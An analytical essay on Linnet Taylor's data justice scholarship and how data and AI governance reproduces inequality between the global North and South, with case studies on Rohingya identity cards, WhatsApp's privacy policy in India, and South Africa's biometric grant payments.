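# Linnet Taylor on AI governance and inequality between the global North and South

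## What Taylor means by data justice

Linnet Taylor has been Professor of International Data Governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands since October 2021. She leads the Global Data Justice project, which aims to develop a framework, informed by ideas of social justice, for governing data technologies worldwide. The European Research Council funded the project through a Starting Grant from its 2017 call, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a literature review for the Alan Turing Institute in London, dates the project's launch to 2018. Its members were still publishing under the project's name in 2025. Taylor trained in development studies, did her doctoral fieldwork in Ghana, and co-writes much of her work.

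In business, data governance usually means the internal procedures that keep a company's handling of data in line with law and standards. *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament that Taylor co-wrote, uses the term more broadly to mean all the public and private actors who decide how anyone may collect, use and share data, together with their laws, standards and working practices. AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. The study also defines AI broadly, to include machine learning, logic-based systems and ordinary statistical methods.

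The "global North" is shorthand for the richer states that hold most economic and political power, and the "global South" for the states, many of them former colonies, that hold less. Scholars contest these terms. Leslie and colleagues warn that Western academics who try to widen the debate may only reinforce the division between core and periphery. They add that data inequality exists within countries as well as between them. People who focus on inequality abroad can overlook Indigenous people in rich states or gig workers whose shifts an algorithm controls, and marginalised groups in poorer states face both kinds of inequality at once. The terms are reasonably good for describing which states write rules and which receive them, but much worse for predicting how a particular person will fare.

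### The 2017 framework

In 2017 Taylor defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. She drew together three proposals that other scholars had made between 2014 and 2016, one about power in open government data, one about international development and one about activism against surveillance.

Taylor's definition grew out of a tension between development studies and surveillance studies, which she described in an email interview published as *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019). From about 2005, mobile phones and internet access spread through lower-income countries, and people there began to leave digital records of their movements, purchases and contacts. Researchers could now study a country without going to it. Development scholars were enthusiastic, with some reason, because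 many people in these countries had no birth certificate, land title or bank account, and better counting could bring them better representation and services. Surveillance scholars had meanwhile shown that databases tend to discipline the people recorded in them, but they had studied mostly rich countries. Taylor takes both sides seriously. She argues that counting the poor to help them is still surveillance, and that people who dislike what the US National Security Agency does with their own data should be wary of a lower standard for people in poverty.

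Her framework has three pillars, and each joins a freedom to take part with a freedom to stay out.

The visibility pillar covers both access to representation through data and informational privacy. People should be visible when that is reasonable under the social contract and benefits them, but they should not have to be visible merely because companies want to extract value from the data that everyday life produces.

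Taylor treats engagement with technology in a similar way. She argues that people should have more equal access to data technologies and a share in the benefits, but should also be free to refuse digital channels when they deal with the state. Her example is a school or police force that insists on communicating through WhatsApp or Facebook, which passes citizens' data to private companies. She says that when people have no choice about dealing with an institution, those dealings should not involve the sale of their data.

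The non-discrimination pillar includes both protection from discrimination by data-driven systems and the ability to challenge it. The freedoms to be seen and to stay unseen are both present in this pillar, though they fit it less neatly. People can avoid some kinds of sorting by staying out of a database, but proving that a system treats a group badly usually requires records of who belongs to the group and what happened to them.

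The pillars draw on the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge social arrangements by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can be healthy, educated and politically recognised. This is partly why the framework sets no fixed rule about the right amount of visibility, since the same record may widen one person's options and narrow another's. Taylor's method is to study how people in different regions experience the use of data about them, look for common concerns, and bring the findings into public debate.

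That openness is also a weakness. When Leslie and colleagues asked 28 survey respondents about the 2017 definition, 26 agreed or strongly agreed that it captured what they meant by data justice. But respondents also complained that it was too broad, that it left fairness, visibility, representation and treatment unexplained, and that it neglected collectives and the history of colonialism. The sample was tiny and highly educated (21 of the 28 held an advanced degree), so the level of agreement means little. The complaint about undefined terms seems right regardless, because the definition depends on the word "fairness" and most of its content has to come from the pillars.

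### Who is the "we"?

Taylor often asks how we should deal with the conflict between a right to be counted and a right to be left alone, if people have both. She then asks who "we" are. Governments, aid agencies, phone companies and data scientists can now decide how poor people appear in data, often from another continent and without asking them.

Researchers have tried to infer poverty from purchases of phone credit, gender from calling patterns, and undocumented work from the movements of a handset. Each inference relies on a proxy that somebody chose, and people in poorer places, who have simpler phones and fewer administrative records, leave far less data to check it against. These small technical choices matter because a wrong guess can misdirect help, and a correct one can be even worse for the person concerned. Taylor told Richterich and Abend that most of what happens to undocumented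 people after someone identifies them does not benefit them.

The other reason for a global framework is that companies trade and combine data across borders, while states mostly try to govern it domestically. Data also tends to gain value as it moves. Many states have adopted data protection laws on the European model, but Taylor expects much of this law to be "fairly toothless" where enforcement is weak. She does not treat the hard cases as a problem only for poor countries. She thinks an identification technology that succeeds in trials on refugees is likely to spread to identification systems worldwide.

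### An identity card for a refugee

Identification is an example of how the pillars work together. Martin and Taylor (2021) note in *Exclusion and inclusion in identification* that an estimated one billion people have no official proof of identity. Identification schemes are meant to give these people access to resources and entitlements, and they also make it easier for states to see and govern them.

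The blog post *Global Data Justice*, by Taylor and Mukiri-Smith, discusses the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. The authorities in Myanmar force them to take identity cards that class them as noncitizens. When they flee to Bangladesh, the UN refugee agency asks them to accept biometric "smart" cards, which tie an identity to bodily features such as fingerprints. Many Rohingya see these cards as serving the same function as Myanmar's cards, and as a means of returning them to Myanmar on terms they did not choose. The post does not apply the pillars of data justice to the case one by one, but this is easy to do.

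A woman who has crossed into Bangladesh without papers, for example, is harmed by her invisibility because no government recognises her claim to protection or services. Registration lets an agency count her and plan for her needs, but officials can use the same record to locate her and arrange her return. Under the visibility pillar, she has an interest in being counted and planned for, and an equally strong interest in preventing officials from using the record to find and return her.

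Engagement with technology concerns the terms on which people use it. A digital identity may help a refugee open an account or find paid work, but if she needs it to get food, her consent is close to meaningless. Rohingya activists therefore demand control over what goes into the database, which goes further than demanding the option to refuse.

The third pillar is the hardest to satisfy. A card from Myanmar marked "noncitizen" may accurately record how Myanmar's law treats its holder. The injustice is in the category, so a more accurate database would only reproduce it. Having documents does not guarantee rights either. In 2013 the constitutional court of the Dominican Republic deprived Dominicans of Haitian descent of their nationality, even though they had birth registrations, identity cards and passports, on the ground that officials had issued these documents improperly.

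Taylor and Mukiri-Smith argue that citizenship is a political settlement, which a database run without the state cannot provide. Their argument does not imply that refugees would be better off unregistered, and they do not say so.

### Data protection and company ethics

Data protection law gives individuals rights over information that identifies them. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Taylor calls data protection "one centrally important tool" but objects to treating it as the whole answer.

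One difficulty is that much of the value and potential harm of data comes from data about groups. Lopez Solano and colleagues give the example of local authorities that buy aggregated location data, stripped of names, to manage crowds. The authority may never learn who anyone is, but its actions still affect everyone in the crowd. Data that few people would consider sensitive can also become sensitive when someone else uses it. Car makers and fleet companies gather telematics (speed, location, seatbelt status, engine temperature) to maintain vehicles, and US border and immigration officials have demanded this data from them to find people.

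Data justice also concerns legitimacy. People in India obtain welfare through Aadhaar, a national biometric database, and civil society organisations complained that businesses could use it to demand access to people's administrative records. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a legitimate state aim did not by itself justify disproportionate means. Taylor reads the dispute as one about the state's right to make its citizens visible, argued in terms of data protection because those were the legal terms available. Data justice so far lacks the statute, regulator and complaints procedure that data protection has. Taylor would presumably acknowledge this gap, since she describes her project as conceptual research.

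She is more critical of company data ethics. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik drew on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019, including observation inside firms and at industry events. They found that companies mostly approached ethics defensively, to win back consumer trust, limit damage to their reputation, or keep regulators from interrupting the digital economy. The codes they examined typically set rules for individual data scientists' behavior and contained little about their employers' business models.

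Taylor and Dencik's clearest illustration is Cambridge Analytica. The firm and its partner, Global Science Research, made Facebook users' data available for targeting voters in the 2016 US presidential election. People at each organisation later said that they had done their own part with due regard for privacy and research ethics. Even if they all told the truth, the operation as a whole was unethical. Taylor and Dencik also cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who told the European Parliament that industry members of an EU expert group on AI had insisted on removing the term "red lines" from its text. That is one participant's account, and the interviewees for the last stage of the research all worked in Europe, so there is less evidence about firms elsewhere. The point about business models does not depend on that evidence, because a code of conduct for employees cannot settle whether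 a company should have the power it has.

### Why AI is a question of data governance

*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025), by Taylor, de Souza, Martin and López-Solano, starts from the fact that AI systems learn from data. It reworks the 2017 agenda into four benchmarks for judging how a society governs both AI and data. A model built from some people's records can also be used to sort other people, who never supplied any data and have no record to correct. Lopez Solano and colleagues therefore argue that AI changes the scale and nature of the problem. It was often a matter of individual rights and control, but it now also involves the claims of groups and the protection of public values in technologies that mostly private firms develop and run.

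Governing data is not enough on its own. The same study stresses that AI depends on large-scale commercial computing infrastructure, which gives more power to those with the most resources, and a government could write excellent rules on data without changing that. When commentators questioned whether data governance still mattered, the project's members replied with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* (2025). The "also" is a sensible concession. Data is one of the places where a public authority can gain some control over AI, and Taylor's case doesn't require it to be the only one.

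In this account, governing means arbitrating between interests. Lopez Solano and colleagues give the example of mobile phone location records, which began as a by-product of billing. The records are now wanted by police forces, sociologists, urban planners, public health bodies and advertisers, some of whom may use them to exclude certain groups from a service. Anyone who writes a rule for these records has to weigh those uses against each other and against the subscriber's wish to be left alone. A rule that treats the records as the phone company's property, to sell as it likes, favours the company, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a technical matter.

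## Whose interests the rules serve and how they spread

Any rule about phone records will suit some parties better than others. Taylor and her co-authors argue that, worldwide, the same parties usually benefit most. They develop this argument across several texts but don't set it out formally, so the version below is a reconstruction and not in their wording.

1. Governing data and AI means arbitrating between competing interests.
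2. The present model of governance favours the largest technology firms and their home states.
3. The rules of this model spread to other countries.
4. The people affected there have little say in making the rules.
5. Governance therefore reproduces global inequality.

The conclusion follows only if the rules that favour the largest firms are also the rules that spread, and they may not be. European data protection law is the best-documented case of a rule spreading, and it gives people rights against the companies that hold their data. The system that most clearly favours large firms is a different one, the lightly regulated American market.

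### Data as something to own

Lopez Solano and colleagues trace the bias in the current model to the assumption that data is an asset that companies can hold and trade much like private property. Individuals get some rights over personal data, and most of the rest is for sale. Without regulation, a free market in data tends to develop, and most of the gains go to whoever can collect and process data at scale. The United States comes closest to this free market. They credit light US regulation with the growth of trillion-dollar markets in advertising, profiling and consumer data, which now make it harder for other countries to shape their own data markets.

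A state with no tech giants of its own can also write rules this way. Singapore's framework, for example, offers legal certainty to firms that trade data through its territory, gives low priority to individuals' claims, and puts no controls on the state's own use of data.

The same assumption appears in trade policy. A December 2020 draft from the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce let states restrict data flows to protect privacy or state security, but named no other right as grounds. The study's evidence about other international bodies is weaker. It quotes a policy brief as the G20's position, but three researchers wrote that brief for the website G20 Insights. It also counts UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, among the supporters of free trade in data, although one of its footnotes quotes UNCTAD as preferring to think of data as shared rather than traded.

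Other governments treat data as a strategic national asset and keep it under state control for security, surveillance and economic planning. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* calls this approach strategic sovereignty. China's Personal Information Protection Law reproduces some of the GDPR's consumer protections, but it does not make privacy a fundamental right or cover the government's own handling of data. Russia requires anyone processing its citizens' data to use servers in Russia. In December 2021 an Indian parliamentary committee described data as an asset of "national importance" and recommended a similar data localisation policy, which would require companies to keep data inside the country.

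China and India write their own rules and also export them, so these examples don't fit any account in which a few Northern states write the rules and everyone else receives them. Lopez Solano and colleagues cite research on a "Beijing effect", in which China supplies digital infrastructure to emerging markets and its approach to data governance spreads with it. India's identification authority said in 2021 that it was working with the World Bank and UN agencies to replicate the design of Aadhaar in other countries.

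The Aadhaar example comes from *Decolonial Data Law and Governance*, by de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor, which introduces a 2024 special issue of ten papers on data, law and decolonisation. One of those papers, Kushang Mishra's study of the Indian state's claim to sovereignty over data, partly answers the objection. De Souza and colleagues take it to show that such a claim can resist foreign companies and still assert a "domestic hegemony" that oppresses marginalised groups.

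So the objection succeeds against a strictly geographical version of the argument, but it weakens the claim about interests less, because a Southern government can write its own rules and still put its citizens' interests last. A more accurate second premise would be that governance favours whoever already controls data, whether companies or governments. The largest firms and their home states would then be the most important case, but not the only one.

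### Rules that companies write

Companies also write rules for themselves. Lopez Solano and colleagues connect this to the view of data as an asset, since it seems natural for a company to decide how to handle data that belongs to it. They add that technology firms have lobbied for self-regulation instead of binding law. Taylor and Dencik's fieldwork on defensive company ethics fits this account. So does a concession by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom the study describes as one of the chief proponents of data ethics as a tool of corporate governance. He wrote in 2021 that "much as it might have been worth trying, self-regulation did not work."

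The study draws on the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt to explain why little compels a company to follow its AI principles when it finds them inconvenient. Medicine and law have professional norms, duties towards patients or clients, and bodies that can discipline members, but AI development has no close equivalent.

A similar worry applies to standards bodies, but the word "standard" has two meanings in this literature. A technical standard is a document, usually voluntary, in which a specialised body sets out how to build or test a product. A law can also become a standard in practice when companies or governments follow it in places where it has no legal force. Lopez Solano and colleagues are referring to the EU's laws when they write of its "de facto role in international standard-setting".

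They argue separately that governing data and AI mainly through private standards bodies and certification would favour a market-driven idea of the public interest, adapt slowly to new applications and often bypass democratic process. This is plausible, since large firms can most easily spare the experts who draft technical standards, but they present it as a general expectation, without figures on who sits on the committees.

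Two other works support this argument. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, reports concern that Southern countries' reliance on European and international standards organisations consolidates the power of Western European, North American and Chinese industries and governments. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, observe that developing countries have the most voice in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and much less in technical bodies such as ISO, the IEEE and the ITU. Not all of these bodies are private, since the ITU is a UN agency with governments as members. The barrier Cai and Guan describe is a lack of technical capacity, and it would remain even if every standards body were public.

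### Who holds the resources

Recent figures support the claim that power over AI is concentrated in very few places. Cai and Guan take their investment figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and their data centre counts from the website Data Center Map. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) gives the distribution of patents.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
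|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $46.4 billion, including $5.9 billion in the UK | Cai and Guan |
| Data centres | 4,438 | about 369 | about 260 in all of Africa | Cai and Guan |
| Share of AI patents | 14.2% | 69.7% | 16.1% | Okolo and Raji |

The US share of private investment is about 83%. The figure for China probably understates its total effort, because it leaves out state spending. The data centre counts are also rough. Cai and Guan elsewhere give a US total of more than 5,400, and any such count gives a small server hall the same weight as an enormous AI campus. On either total, Africa has less than 6% as many data centres as the United States. Companies produced over 90% of significant AI models in 2025, and the United States and China led. In the regional statistics that Cai and Guan use, all other countries together produced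 fewer than ten models.

Cai and Guan describe one way that money and computing power can become power over rules. A country with large model developers is well placed to turn those companies' safety practices, testing methods and compliance tools into de facto standards. The United States also influences other countries through cloud platforms, access to models and controls on chip exports, none of which requires a treaty. Cai and Guan argue that in many Southern countries, transnational companies do more than the government to design the local AI ecosystem.

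Rule-making is similarly concentrated. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% came from Latin America and Africa. Sixteen countries have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Okolo and Raji call the first binding international instrument in the field. As of July 2025, none was from what they call the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to negotiate the text. These counts probably understate the imbalance in influence, because one widely copied law can matter more than a hundred guidelines, and the law that others copy most is European.

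### How European rules travel

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this process the Brussels effect. As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises her theory, the EU combines a very large market with strict rules, and companies that want to sell there often adopt those rules even where the rules have no legal force. Governments may then follow. The process has at least four routes, which involve quite different amounts of pressure.

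*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) examines Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe, which must comply with EU rules on AI or give up the whole market. Once they have paid to comply, they have a reason to lobby their own government to impose the same requirements on domestic competitors. This lobbying is a prediction and has not happened in Guatemala, but the incentive is real. If it succeeded, the rules these exporters follow would become national law. Local exporters could do most of the lobbying, while firms that never sell to Europe would share the cost of compliance.

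The GDPR allows personal data to flow to countries whose data protection law the EU judges "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to its own. Lopez Solano and colleagues say that countries still drafting such laws therefore tend to adopt the EU's division between personal and non-personal data. Countries that copy the framework also inherit its weak protection against harms to groups.

In the special issue, Patricia Boshe and Carolina Goberna cite African and Latin American countries that used the GDPR as a blueprint, and Verónica Mery describes the EU's advisory role in Chile's data protection law. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supports both data protection legislation and the digitisation of identity systems in the same African countries. AI law may be spreading the same way. Okolo and Raji describe bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico that sort AI systems by risk, as the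 EU's AI Act does. A legislature may copy a template because it is good, because copying saves a small ministry a lot of drafting, or because a donor is paying for the work, and the resulting statute can look the same in each case.

Trade deals are the route with the thinnest evidence. Lopez Solano and colleagues say that EU trade agreements have let firms obtain data from the South while leaving the damage to privacy there. They rely on a 2021 report by the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation. De Souza and colleagues cite scholars' forecast that the EU would promote the AI Act through trade negotiations. The two claims also describe different pressures, the removal of barriers to data and the export of regulation.

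De Souza and colleagues see this as a form of coloniality, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano for relations of domination that outlast colonial rule. They write that institutions promote or impose Euro-American rules "forcibly", and that poorer countries often have no choice if they want to protect their trade with the EU. This seems too strong a description of cases where countries copy the rules, and their own examples show governments making choices. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa added localisation provisions to their data protection laws. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014, which predates the GDPR, requires data processing to respect the rights of local communities as well as individuals. De Souza and colleagues think localisation can counter colonial control over data "where equitably enforced". That condition is important because localisation can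 also tighten state control, as it does in Russia.

They also link the rules that spread to the interests of large firms, arguing that the GDPR serves to promote market interests more than to protect rights. Their evidence is that it permits some automated decisions with limited protections and that its provisions on international transfers encourage data to leave the countries where it originates. If they are right, the argument has no gap between its second and third premises. But Lopez Solano and colleagues (two of whom, Taylor and de Souza, also wrote the later text) had described the GDPR as aiming both to secure fundamental rights and to stimulate protected flows of data. The earlier description is fairer, and the experience of WhatsApp's users in India helps to show why.

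### WhatsApp in Europe and India

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that covered data sharing with its parent company, Facebook (now Meta). Lopez Solano and colleagues say that Europeans could opt out because of the GDPR and that Indians could not. Their only evidence for the claim about Europeans is an article in India Today, so "opt out" may not describe the European arrangement exactly. Courts and regulators have documented the situation in India in detail.

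India's competition regulator ordered an investigation of WhatsApp in March 2021, according to a timeline from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. WhatsApp challenged the order, but the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in October 2022. In November 2024 the regulator fined Meta ₹213.14 crore (about $25 million) and barred some data sharing for five years. JURIST's *Meta to appeal India penalty on WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024) reports that the regulator found WhatsApp had abused a dominant position by making data sharing compulsory on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis.

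An appeal tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025 but removed the five-year ban. Accounts of its reasoning differ. The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* reports that the tribunal agreed that data sharing strengthened Meta in online advertising, while the trade publication Legal Era reports that it rejected the finding that WhatsApp had used its dominance in messaging to protect that position. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, the tribunal specified in December 2025 that users must have a choice about data sharing for any purpose other than WhatsApp's own service, including advertising. In February 2026, with their main appeals still pending, the companies undertook to comply by 16 March.

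The WhatsApp case is awkward for a critique of European rules spreading abroad. Indian users were worse off because they lacked European-style protection, and Lopez Solano and colleagues note that the Indian government wrote to WhatsApp citing the treatment of Europeans as a benchmark. The spread of a rule therefore cannot be unjust in itself. When companies follow a rule abroad, this shows only that breaking it would be costly, and a rule's foreign origin is equally poor evidence that it does harm.

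At the same time, the WhatsApp case is good evidence for the claim about whose interests prevail. The company offered the same product on worse terms where it expected less resistance. De Souza and colleagues argue more generally that technology firms treat regions differently depending on each state's capacity to push back. Taylor and her co-authors can make this claim without opposing European rules as such. The 2022 study states that the EU's effects elsewhere may be positive or negative, and it raises WhatsApp while discussing the EU's responsibility for those effects.

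India obtained a choice for its WhatsApp users through its own competition law, without needing to copy the GDPR. This took more than five years, and India is an enormous market that WhatsApp would not want to lose. A small country with a new regulator would probably have had much less bargaining power.

### A divided South

Enforceable protection is scarce across the South. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that when a Southern country had an active framework for a policy area, the framework was non-binding in 78% of cases. Northern countries accounted for 67 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the previous edition, and the EU AI Act drove 51 of them, all within EU member states. The language of responsible AI has therefore spread much further than laws to enforce it.

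Companies' privacy policies show a similar pattern. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their policies, but that only Mistral, a European company, explicitly refers to the AI Act. The Act was still new, and privacy policies are an odd place to look for compliance with a law about AI systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that European AI law will spread as European data protection law did.

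The effect of a foreign rule depends heavily on the country that receives it. Cai and Guan sort Southern states into four groups by capability and priorities. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates try to shape rules of their own. The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia use flexible, non-binding guidance to balance outside frameworks against each other, while most African Union members put development first. Pacific and Caribbean island states depend largely on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe China's initiatives noticeably more favourably than American policy, but the differences they describe within the South do not depend on that. More than 95% of people in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates use the internet, compared with about 41% in Nigeria and 32% in Rwanda.

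States differ in their interests as well as their capacity. According to Cai and Guan, more capable states want competitive industries and influence over global standards, while poorer ones want infrastructure and finance. LaForge writes that many developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits in farming, health and education. Heavy licensing or reporting duties that the EU can administer might hold back start-ups in Nairobi. Kenya's government could reasonably want European-style rights for the country's WhatsApp users but reject similar licensing rules for its AI companies.

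Many governments combine sources. They may take data protection law from the EU, cloud services from American firms, infrastructure from China and ethical principles from UNESCO. Cai and Guan call this pragmatic, but they warn that the pieces were not designed to fit together, and that national regulators, who have the fewest staff in the poorest countries, have to reconcile them.

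## Who is left out of the decisions

The fourth premise concerns people who, unlike a regulator reconciling European law with American cloud contracts, live with the rules but have little say in them, according to Taylor and her co-authors. "Little say" can mean that people have no part in making the rules, that they have no legal right to complain when a system harms them, or that the rule-makers never counted them among the people the rules should protect.

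Taylor's texts describe all three without separating them, but they need different remedies. For example, someone can sue over a system she had no part in designing, and a government can take part in negotiations while its citizens have nowhere to complain. Lopez Solano and colleagues put most weight on who counts. They argue that good governance has to settle which people matter, and how, as well as which data matters. They say the developers and users of AI commonly disregard the wishes of non-citizens, criminal suspects and welfare recipients.

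### Group privacy and abnormal justice

Scholars use the term group privacy for people's interest in not being harmed through data about a group, even if no record identifies them. Lopez Solano and colleagues give the example of satellite images that showed settlements in South Sudan during a period of genocidal attacks. They report that the attackers hacked the images and learned from them where people lived and which settlements they had not yet reached. The images showed no people, so a law that separates personal from non-personal data would normally treat them as harmless.

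Cambridge Analytica used detailed individual records of 300,000 Facebook users to build a group of "lookalikes", people of similar types. This let it target 50 million US voters, most of whom had contributed nothing to the original analysis.

Because of problems like these, Taylor doubts that "responsible AI" is an adequate goal. In *Can AI governance be progressive?*, Taylor (2023) distinguishes responsibility as an ideal, which combines accountability, transparency and good intentions, from the political purposes the word serves in practice. The paper's 2022 preprint argues more bluntly that guidelines and "responsible data" initiatives broke down when faced with the politics of inclusion and exclusion. This seems right, since a company can keep every promise in its guidelines without asking the people affected whether they want the system.

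Taylor turns instead to the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who uses the term "abnormal justice" for disputes in which people disagree about the terms of the argument as well as the answer. In an ordinary lawsuit, both sides accept what kind of wrong is at issue, who may bring a claim and which court decides. Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe explain how data puts all three in dispute. People disagree about what justice covers, such as whether data is a resource to share out or a means of sorting people. They disagree about whose claims count, because data systems cross the borders that define a citizenry. They also disagree about how to decide, since some propose computational measures of fairness while others want a court.

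The EU's AI Act is a good example, though not one of Taylor's. A member of the European Parliament sees a law about products sold in Europe, passed by people Europeans elected, while a Guatemalan exporter who has to obey it sees a law passed by a parliament no Guatemalan can vote for. Even if they agreed on every fact about the Act, they would have no shared institution to settle whether Guatemalans should have had a say.

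Taylor prefers Fraser's approach because it requires understanding how affected groups define their own interests. She combines it with "agonistic pluralism", the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that democracy should give lasting disagreement a legitimate place and not try to resolve it through consensus. This suits groups that already know they are groups, such as Rohingya refugees, but it works much less well for the people Cambridge Analytica grouped as lookalikes, who could hardly define the interests of a category they didn't know existed. An investigator with access to the company's records would first have to discover the grouping.

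### South Africa's welfare payments

In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency hired Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), a subsidiary of the technology firm Net1, to pay social grants across the country. CPS became a monopoly because it could combine electronic payments with biometric checks. It then used the data it gathered to create a private market in which Net1's other subsidiaries sold products to grant recipients and took payment directly from their welfare accounts. *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) describes the result as domination, which the political theorist Frank Lovett characterises by dependency, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness.

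Loans were one of these products. TechCentral reported a fee of R280 on a six-month R800 loan, equivalent to 70% annual interest, when the child support grant was R310 a month. Net1 pointed out that such charges complied with national credit regulations. Other deductions were unlawful or fraudulent, according to Daily Maverick's *Glitch in the system*, and recipients found it nearly impossible to get redress because they had to do everything through a call centre.

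According to Breckenridge (2018), the Constitutional Court invalidated Net1's contract in a series of rulings between September 2012 and May 2014. Taylor goes further and writes that the litigation proved corrupt practices, which an invalid contract does not establish by itself. CPS kept paying the grants after the rulings because the state had no replacement. In 2017 the human rights group Black Sash asked the court to supervise another short-term contract with Net1 and the search for a new system. TechCentral reported that more than 17 million people depended on the payments.

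That year Net1's co-founder, Serge Belamant, boasted that the agency would "need to use pigeons" to deliver grants without CPS. CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, calls this an exaggeration, but the agency had to cut pay points from 10,000 to 1,740 when it moved to the Post Office in 2018. Rural recipients had to pay transport costs and bank fees to withdraw their grants.

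Grant recipients were thus counted, in the sense that the system existed to serve them and a rights group could go to the country's highest court on their behalf. But they had no part in the decision to give one company the payments, and they could not refuse its services. Being able to sue also helps much less when the state cannot function without the defendant. The case is good evidence that affected people lack a say, but it is weak evidence of Northern power over the South, because a South African government signed the contract and Net1 ran its business from Johannesburg.

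### Migrants and refugees

Lopez Solano and colleagues write that migrants could in theory challenge intrusive border technologies as illegitimate, but lack the standing to do so. Taken literally, this is too strong, at least in Europe, where the GDPR protects people whatever their nationality and asylum seekers can appeal against a refusal. The researchers argue more convincingly that officials who assess a claim with a faulty system may deport the claimant before anyone discovers the fault, and that it is very hard to pursue a complaint from another country.

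The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act named migrants as needing particular protection from polygraphs and emotion-detection tools, but it gave nobody, citizen or migrant, a way to complain about an AI system. The Act adopted in 2024 does let people complain to a national authority, so this criticism is partly out of date. Lopez Solano and colleagues also objected to the draft's assumption that people who know a system is reading their emotions can "step back" from the situation, which someone who has to cross a border for her own safety can't do.

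Secrecy makes decisions even harder to challenge, because migrants cannot contest predictions they have never heard of. The EU invited companies to produce migration statistics from big data, and some offered to track and predict migrants' movements. Taylor reports that when Frontex, the EU's border agency, received a request in 2019 for documents about this work, it identified 28 and refused access to 27, citing companies' commercial interests. Lopez Solano and colleagues add that in many humanitarian crises, the organisations that collect refugees' data answer mostly to states and much less to the refugees.

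Citizens of rich countries can also lack legal standing abroad. Europeans could not claim privacy rights in the United States when their data reached US intelligence agencies. But the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems could go to European courts, and his case ended Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which companies had sent the data. Refugees usually have no home court that would protect them in this way.

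### Fingerprints from India to South Africa

Lopez Solano and colleagues also argue that present exclusions have a long history. Their main example comes from the historian Keith Breckenridge. Officials first developed fingerprinting as a tool of government in colonial India, and the Indian Colonial Service brought it to South Africa. The colonial state there needed to identify people to control trade, allocate labour and enforce racial divisions. Later governments repeatedly tried to build a national biometric database, but succeeded only with digital technology.

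Colonial officials obsessively registered their subjects but did not recognize them as people with a claim on the state. Better data would not fix that, as with Myanmar's "noncitizen" cards.

In *Biometric State*, Breckenridge describes a triangle between India, Britain and the Witwatersrand, South Africa's gold-mining region, which is more complex than a transfer from India to South Africa. He traces the present biometric systems of India, Mexico, Nigeria and Ghana back to South African experience. *The Birth of Biometric Security* places the beginnings of modern biometrics in nineteenth-century London and Paris as well as colonial India, so some of these methods came from policing Europeans.

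This is good evidence that identification systems and administrative habits last. It is weaker support for Lopez Solano and colleagues' claim that past exclusion is the best guide to who will suffer exploitation now. After apartheid, South African officials adopted biometrics partly because they hoped to pay everyone by one impartial standard, which is nearly the opposite of the colonial purpose. The harm after 2012 came from a monopoly that could deduct money from poor people's accounts, and a company that checked identity another way could have done the same. The history better explains why South African officials thought of fingerprints than why poor people were later harmed.

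### The forums of 2025 and 2026

Southern governments have recently gained more prominent roles. South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, the first African country to do so, and India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, describes how little South Africa achieved as chair. It sought strong ministerial declarations from the task force on AI and the working group on the digital economy, but got chair's statements that kept few of the actions on equality and solidarity. The United States obstructed South Africa's presidency and then excluded the country from the 2026 G20. Gillwald, who founded the policy institute Research ICT Africa, is openly critical of the Western powers, but the downgrading of the documents is a matter of record.

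In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis of TEDIC, a digital rights organisation in Paraguay, writes that civil society organisations had no place at the negotiating tables at the New Delhi summit or its predecessor in Paris in 2025. A coalition that includes TEDIC brought together more than 500 participants and about 120 speakers for its own discussions of AI governance, but they had no part in the summit's negotiations, and the final declaration bound no state. Sequera Buzarquis also writes that people in New Delhi constantly invoked the "Global South", but as a label that outsiders had applied to very different countries. This is a campaigner's account, but it would be surprising if governments had let civil society organisations negotiate.

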